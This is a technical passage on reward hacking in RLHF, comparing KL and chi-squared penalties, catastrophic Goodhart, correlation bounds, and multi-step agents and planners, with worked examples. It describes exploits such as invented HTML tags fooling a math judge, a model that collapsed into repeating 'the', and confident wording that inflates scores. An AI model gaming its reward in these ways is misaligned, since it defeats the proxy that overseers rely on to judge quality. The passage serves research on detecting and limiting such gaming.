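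Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do measure gold reward during training, but their transport cost is between reward functions instead of responses. An imagined adversary may change the proxy rewards for a prompt by a total of δ. The policy minimizes its worst-case regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for the changed rewards. With two responses that score 1 and 0, the policy with the least worst-case regret always gives the first if δ is at most 1, but gives it only 75% of the time if δ is 2. The reference policy's probabilities do not enter the calculation. Peak gold reward was 1.43 with this method, 1.27 with GRPO and 1.20 with PPO. Wang and colleagues argue that holding a policy near its reference can suppress valuable improvements without correcting the reward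 it maximizes. Their result supports modeling uncertainty about the proxy directly, but it is not evidence for putting a transport cost on responses.

### Whether similar wording takes less effort to game

Unlike KL, a transport penalty on tokens penalizes small changes only lightly, as manipulation costs do. To be a manipulation cost in the full sense, it would also need distance in meaning to reflect the effort of gaming, and there is little reason to expect that.

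Some exploits use text far from anything the reference policy would write, such as the invented HTML tags that fooled the math judge. A transport penalty should discourage those, as KL does. Others need only small changes of wording. For example, replacing "probably" with "definitely" may raise the score from a reward model that favors confident answers. The two words are close in meaning, so a transport penalty could penalize this kind of gaming less than KL does. Padding a response means choosing another word over the token that ends it, and the distance between those two has no obvious connection with effort.

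Embedding distance is also symmetric, so changing a wrong date to the right one has the same cost as the reverse. Tsirtsis and colleagues, by contrast, study costs that are zero when a person becomes less likely to repay a loan and that rise the more likely she becomes to repay it. Such costs depend on the outcome the lender cares about, which embeddings do not measure.

A designer could choose a different cost for each pair of responses, and the transport formula would still work. But the designer would have to know which changes are gaming and, as the three-response example showed, get the costs nearly right.

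## Rare exploits that cost little KL, and penalties that charge more for them

KL divergence is an average over everything the trained policy writes, so a policy can have a low KL divergence from the reference policy while sometimes using an exploit that the reference would almost never produce.

Suppose the reference policy gives an exploit a probability of q. The trained policy uses it with probability α and otherwise behaves like the reference. If α is small but much larger than q, the KL distance is about

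α log(α/q).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* applies this approximation to reward-model exploits. The exact distance is lower by about α, because every other response becomes slightly less likely.

An exploit with a surprisal of 20 nats appears about twice in a billion responses from the reference policy. A policy that always uses it on 1% of prompts, and matches the reference on the rest, has a KL divergence of 20 nats on those prompts and 0.2 nats on average. A policy that uses it 1% of the time on every prompt has an average divergence of only 0.14 nats. Both policies produce the exploit in one response in a hundred, about five million times as often as the reference. Both average divergences are smaller than the 0.37 nats needed to turn an even choice between two responses into a 90% preference for one.

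### A price per nat and a shared budget

Under a fixed β, the reward advantage an exploit needs on a prompt does not depend on how many prompts it works on. The objective averages reward minus β times KL over prompts, so the best policy for each prompt does not depend on the others. An exploit with probability e^-20 under the reference policy has to outscore all other responses by 20β to become as likely as all of them together. Similarly, a loan applicant's cost of changing her features does not depend on how many other applicants change theirs.

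When a KL budget is averaged over prompts, the best policy allocates it wherever an additional nat adds the most reward. Suppose rewards on every prompt are normally distributed under the reference policy with a standard deviation of 1, so that k nats can raise the average reward by √(2k), and the budget is 0.2 nats per prompt. Without exploits, every prompt gets 0.2 nats and gains 0.63, and β, the reward per additional nat, is 1.58. Now suppose that 1% of prompts also allow a 20-nat exploit with a proxy reward of 40, or 2 per nat. The best policy uses the exploit in about 42% of its responses to those prompts. They then take up nearly 40% of the budget, which leaves the other prompts only 0.12 nats each and reduces their gain to 0.50.

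If β stayed at 1.58 instead, the other prompts would be unaffected, but the exploit would appear in more than 99% of responses to prompts where it works, and the average KL distance would double to about 0.4 nats. Limiting each prompt to 0.2 nats would control the exploit best, holding it to at most 1.4% of responses. Ziegler and colleagues' controller acts as a shared budget because it adjusts a single β to keep the average KL distance near a target.

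### Rewards with heavy tails

How much a rare exploit can raise the average reward depends on how high its score can go. *Catastrophic Goodhart* studies rewards with no upper limit, treating proxy reward as gold reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

By the main theorem, if proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policy reaches any given average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The proof raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. Such scores are at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is about c/t times the log of the factor by which that probability rises. Under a heavy tail, this log grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

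For c = 1, the table shows that the average proxy reward rises by about 1.5 in the heavy-tailed case and by about 1 in the other two.

| Chance of a reward above t | KL distance at t = 100 | KL distance at t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| e^−t (exponential) | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Normal distribution | 50 | 5,000 |

If gold reward has a light tail, a tiny KL distance can barely change its average. Proxy reward can then grow without limit while gold reward stays where it started, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. The result also applies to language models because they generate responses one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of whole responses corresponds to some policy.

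The earlier formula for the optimal policy fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Z, the reference policy's average of exp(r/β), is then infinite for every β, so the objective has no maximum however large the KL coefficient β is. Real models have a finite number of possible responses, which keeps Z finite, but their scores can still follow a heavy-tailed distribution up to their maximum.

The theorem guarantees that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. The paper predicts that under a fixed β, proxy reward and KL distance would more likely both keep growing, which could leave room for real gains. Its outlook is worse for training that holds KL at a target, because once average proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can free up KL for this by letting its other responses get worse.

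### Light tails and independent errors

With light tails and an error independent of gold reward, weakening the penalty raises gold reward. If gold reward has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β falls to zero. This is because exp(r/β) splits into one factor for gold reward and another for the error, so tilting by the proxy changes the distribution of gold reward exactly as tilting by gold reward itself would. If gold reward and the error are normal, with variances of 1 and 0.5, the policy at β = 1 raises mean gold reward by 1, with or without the error. The error only increases the KL divergence, from 0.5 to 0.75 nats.

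Independence is essential, and an error that averages zero at every level of quality is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except where gold reward lies between −1 and 1. There, the proxy has a normal error with a variance of 4. The highest proxy rewards then nearly all come from mediocre responses with lucky errors, so gold reward stops growing. (The paper puts its limit at 0, but high totals favor the upper end of the range, so the limit is 1.)

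Simulations of best-of-n sampling, with n up to 65,536, fit the theory. Gold reward rose steadily with n when errors were normally distributed. When errors came from a heavy-tailed lognormal or Student's t-distribution, gold reward rose and then fell, usually starting to fall at an n of about 100 or 1,000. When they came from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never noticeably improved gold reward.

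The researchers also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO on a proxy with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training code adjusted the KL penalty to steer KL toward a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual, but later its responses consisted largely of that word and the proxy reward passed a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, so the run shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show that ordinary RLHF is prone to it.

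### Testing reward models for heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two public reward models, Starling (7 billion parameters) and a Pythia-based model (1.4 billion). The researchers used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which settles on a stable value if a tail is heavy. The Pythia model's scores looked normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the Llama text. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether the tail was heavy in the strict sense.

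Random samples give little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that maximized Starling's score. The best one scored 2.2377, and the Llama model gave it a log probability of −1,339.7. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would be about 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats from the reference.

The paper reports the resulting gain in average reward as 0.02571, but its inputs give 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.0190. The reported gain would be correct if the base reward were −0.3329, so the paper probably dropped a minus sign. Either gain is tiny for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. With normally distributed rewards, the σ√(2K) limit would allow a gain of 5.2 standard deviations at that divergence.

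The exploit that the search found was therefore a poor use of KL. A stronger search might find better ones, and light-tailed rewards suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Independent light-tailed errors also would not explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. The paper's preferred explanation is that errors depend on quality, as in the three-response example, where the proxy overrates only the bad response. Light tails rule out unlimited reward at a vanishing KL distance, but not ordinary overoptimization.

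### A penalty on the ratio itself

KL grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier a response has become. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

χ² = (average of π/ρ over the trained policy's responses) − 1.

For the policy that uses the 20-nat exploit 1% of the time, KL is 0.14 and χ² is about 48,500. To keep χ² below 1, the policy would have to use the exploit less than once in 22,000 responses. In the heavy-tailed case from the table, raising the threshold from 100 to 10,000 lowers KL from 0.08 to 0.002 but increases χ² from 100 to 10,000.

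Maximizing average reward minus (λ/2)χ² gives a policy with

π(y)/ρ(y) = max{0, (r(y) − c)/λ},

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows in a straight line with reward, whereas under KL it grows exponentially.

In the three-response example, the ordinary answer, the better answer and the exploit have reference probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. At λ = 0.12, the chi-squared policy gives the better answer 75% of the time, the exploit 25% and the ordinary answer never. Its average gold reward is 0.50, compared with at most about 0.095 under a KL penalty of any strength. The chi-squared policy has a KL divergence of 2.4 nats from the reference. A KL-penalized policy with the same divergence uses the exploit 64% of the time and has an average gold reward of −0.50.

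As λ falls toward 0.12, gold reward rises in proportion to the covariance of the two rewards under the reference policy divided by λ. This covariance is positive because the better answer is nine times as common as the exploit. Below 0.12, the ordinary answer has zero probability, and the exploit starts to displace the better answer. Gold reward turns negative when λ is below 0.045, so a chi-squared penalty that is too weak also leads to overoptimization.

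### A lower bound on gold reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses chi-squared divergence to bound the damage from a flawed proxy. The paper defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates with gold reward on the reference policy's behavior. It defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing the proxy brings gold reward below the reference policy's level.

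Let C be the correlation, and let σ_proxy and σ_gold be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. For any policy that gives positive probability only to responses the reference policy can give,

(gold gain)/σ_gold ≥ (1/C) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − C²) χ²)].

To see why, we can scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals C times the gold reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − C². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The remainder can therefore account for at most √((1 − C²) χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from gold reward. This argument requires only finite variance, while the σ√(2K) limit also requires light tails.

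In the three-response example, C is 0.40. For the chi-squared policy at λ = 0.12, the bound guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.22, and the actual gain is 0.42. For the KL-penalized policy at β = 1, the bound allows a gold loss of up to 0.053, and the actual loss is 0.047.

The bound suggests a penalty of σ_proxy √(1 − C²) times √χ², which is weaker for a better proxy. But a designer who can't measure gold reward has to estimate C. The bound can also be too cautious. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the bound never guarantees an improvement.

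### Chi-squared and KL in a language-model test

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median gold reward over five random seeds (± standard deviation) was 16.94 ± 0.07 for chi-squared and 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced gold reward to 9.16 ± 0.80.

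Either penalty is far better than none. But the gap of 0.13 between them is half the standard deviation under the KL penalty, and about one standard error with five seeds per group, so it doesn't show that chi-squared gives better policies in a typical run.

Other results also suggest that chi-squared is reliable. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o mini preferred the chi-squared policies to the starting model 52.0% to 54.0% of the time, depending on the seed. For KL the range was 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. Chi-squared also beat the reference policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08.

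Part of KL's instability may come from how the code estimated it. Laidlaw and colleagues put the K3 estimator directly in the training loss, and *A Comedy of Estimators* found that this did worse than versions with unbiased gradients.

### Why KL gives weaker guarantees

Chi-squared divergence also bounds how much a reward model's error can grow under a new policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) use a policy's coverage in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Coverage is the average of π/ρ over the policy's own responses, and it equals 1 + χ². If a reward model has a typical error of e when comparing two reference responses, its average error when comparing the new policy's responses with reference responses is at most about e times the square root of coverage. For a policy with a coverage of 2, this limit is 1.4e. For the policy that uses the 20-nat exploit 1% of the time, the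 limit is 220e, even though the KL distance is only 0.14 nats.

A chi-squared penalty therefore matches the potential harm from exploiting the reward model more closely than a KL penalty does, because it rises where the reward model may be wrong. Huang and colleagues use this to prove a guarantee for policies trained on n preference comparisons. With a well-chosen penalty coefficient, their policy falls short of any competing policy by at most an amount proportional to √(coverage/n), where coverage is the competing policy's. Guarantees for DPO and similar KL-based methods depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could have produced.

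The difference comes from how much the optimal policy can raise a single response's probability. If rewards range from 0 to R, the policy can multiply that probability by at most about 1 + R/β under their penalty, but by up to roughly exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those factors are 11 and about 22,000. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/ρ) in the implicit reward with π/ρ + log(π/ρ). The resulting penalty combines chi-squared and KL terms, and the KL term keeps every probability above zero.

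In one of their examples, a safe response has reward 0.5 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. All other responses have reward 0. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may give the high score to the wrong one.

With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL policy then gives the worthless rare response about 96% of the time. The mixed penalty gives it 0.5% of the time and falls short of the safe response by about 0.003. The KL policy does much better in this example with β near 0.145, falling short by about 0.03. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every β.

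### Agents that act over many steps

A chatbot's response to a prompt can be treated as a single action, but an agent that takes many steps also changes the situations it will face later, so small changes in its actions can add up. In an example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy sets insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, and the proxy reward gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's distribution of doses, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

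A simplified version of a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues shows that a small change in an agent's actions can greatly change how long it spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a good state, the task lasts around 100 steps, and the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of moving to a bad state that the agent can't leave. The agent then spends about half its time in the good state. Raising the chance to 2% adds only 0.004 nats of KL for each step in the good state, but the agent now spends only about a third of its time there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on average differences between action distributions, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in gold reward.

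They therefore penalize changes in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The table gives the median gold reward for three simulations, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Glucose and traffic scores are in thousands, and higher is better.

| Training | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
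| KL on actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 |
| KL on states and actions visited | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions visited | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 |
| Trained on gold reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented reward hacking but gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalties on visits achieved more than 80% of the gain available from training on gold reward. The choice between penalizing actions and penalizing visits mattered much more there than the choice between KL and chi-squared. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized only the states visited in the pandemic task, KL did slightly better than chi-squared (−10.24 against −10.68).

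A penalty on state visits is closer to a manipulation cost, which depends on the features a person ends up with, but it is harder for the designer to know. Code can compute the log ratio of two policies' action probabilities exactly, but Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy visited each state.

For a chatbot answering a single prompt, penalties on actions and on visits to states are equivalent. Each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so the chatbot can't change which texts it reaches without changing which tokens it chooses. The equivalence fails when an agent uses tools or talks with people, because their replies are partly random and different actions can lead to the same state.

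### Planners that search against learned rewards

Some robots use a learned reward to choose among plans while they act, without training a new policy. Bakshi and Bose (2026) used simulations to test this in *Goodhart in the Planner*. At each step, their planner creates 256 candidate plans by adding random noise to a plan from a policy trained to imitate existing behavior. A reward model scores the candidates, and the planner executes the first action of their weighted average. The standard weights are an exponential tilting of the candidates by score, with a temperature in place of β. A lower temperature means harder search.

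The table gives the true return for hard search. The numbers in parentheses are successful runs.

| Planner | Cheetah (running) | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate-slide, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no search | 412 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
| Search with true reward | 980 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |
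| Learned reward, exponential weights | 262 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Learned reward, chi-squared weights | 364 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Learned reward, calibrated chi-squared | 357 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The human labels produced the worst results, although the reward model trained on them predicted held-out choices with 97% accuracy. Bakshi and Bose trace the failure to 55 pairs of clips that the labeler could not tell apart. The planner has to choose among many similar plans, so it depends on those close comparisons. Held-out accuracy was misleading in other cases too. One drawer model was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true returns.

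Chi-squared weights at the same low temperature did little to help on the drawer and plate tasks. When Bakshi and Bose compared the two rules at equal KL distances, true returns were similar, so chi-squared helped mainly by staying closer to the reference. These similar returns seem to conflict with the three-response example, where the two penalties gave opposite results at 2.4 nats. But 256 equally weighted candidates cannot include an exploit rarer than 1 in 256, and no choice among them can exceed 5.5 nats. The planner experiments therefore provide little evidence about exploits at 20 nats, where the two penalties differ most.

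The calibrated rule works better because it sets the temperature from the reward model's likely error. If the errors on the candidates have a standard deviation of σ, selecting among them can yield up to σ√χ² less reward than the scores predict. Bakshi and Bose prove that chi-squared weights give the best guaranteed result when the temperature times √χ² equals σ. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores themselves, no search can guarantee a gain, and the rule weights all candidates equally. It did this for the reward model trained on human labels, so the drawer opened every time. The rule's caution makes it do worse on tasks where search helps, including a window-opening task.

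Someone has to rank 100 pairs of the planner's candidates to estimate σ. The results in the table use rankings by true return, which a real robot would not have. When the author who had labeled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the rule relied too much on the reward model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened in all 10.

Better labels helped more than any change to the weights. When Bakshi and Bose replaced half of the 500 synthetic drawer labels with comparisons from the planner's own runs, hard search with the standard weights scored 834 instead of 504. Combining these labels with an average of five reward models, minus a penalty where the models disagree, raised the score to 975, above the cloned policy's 898.
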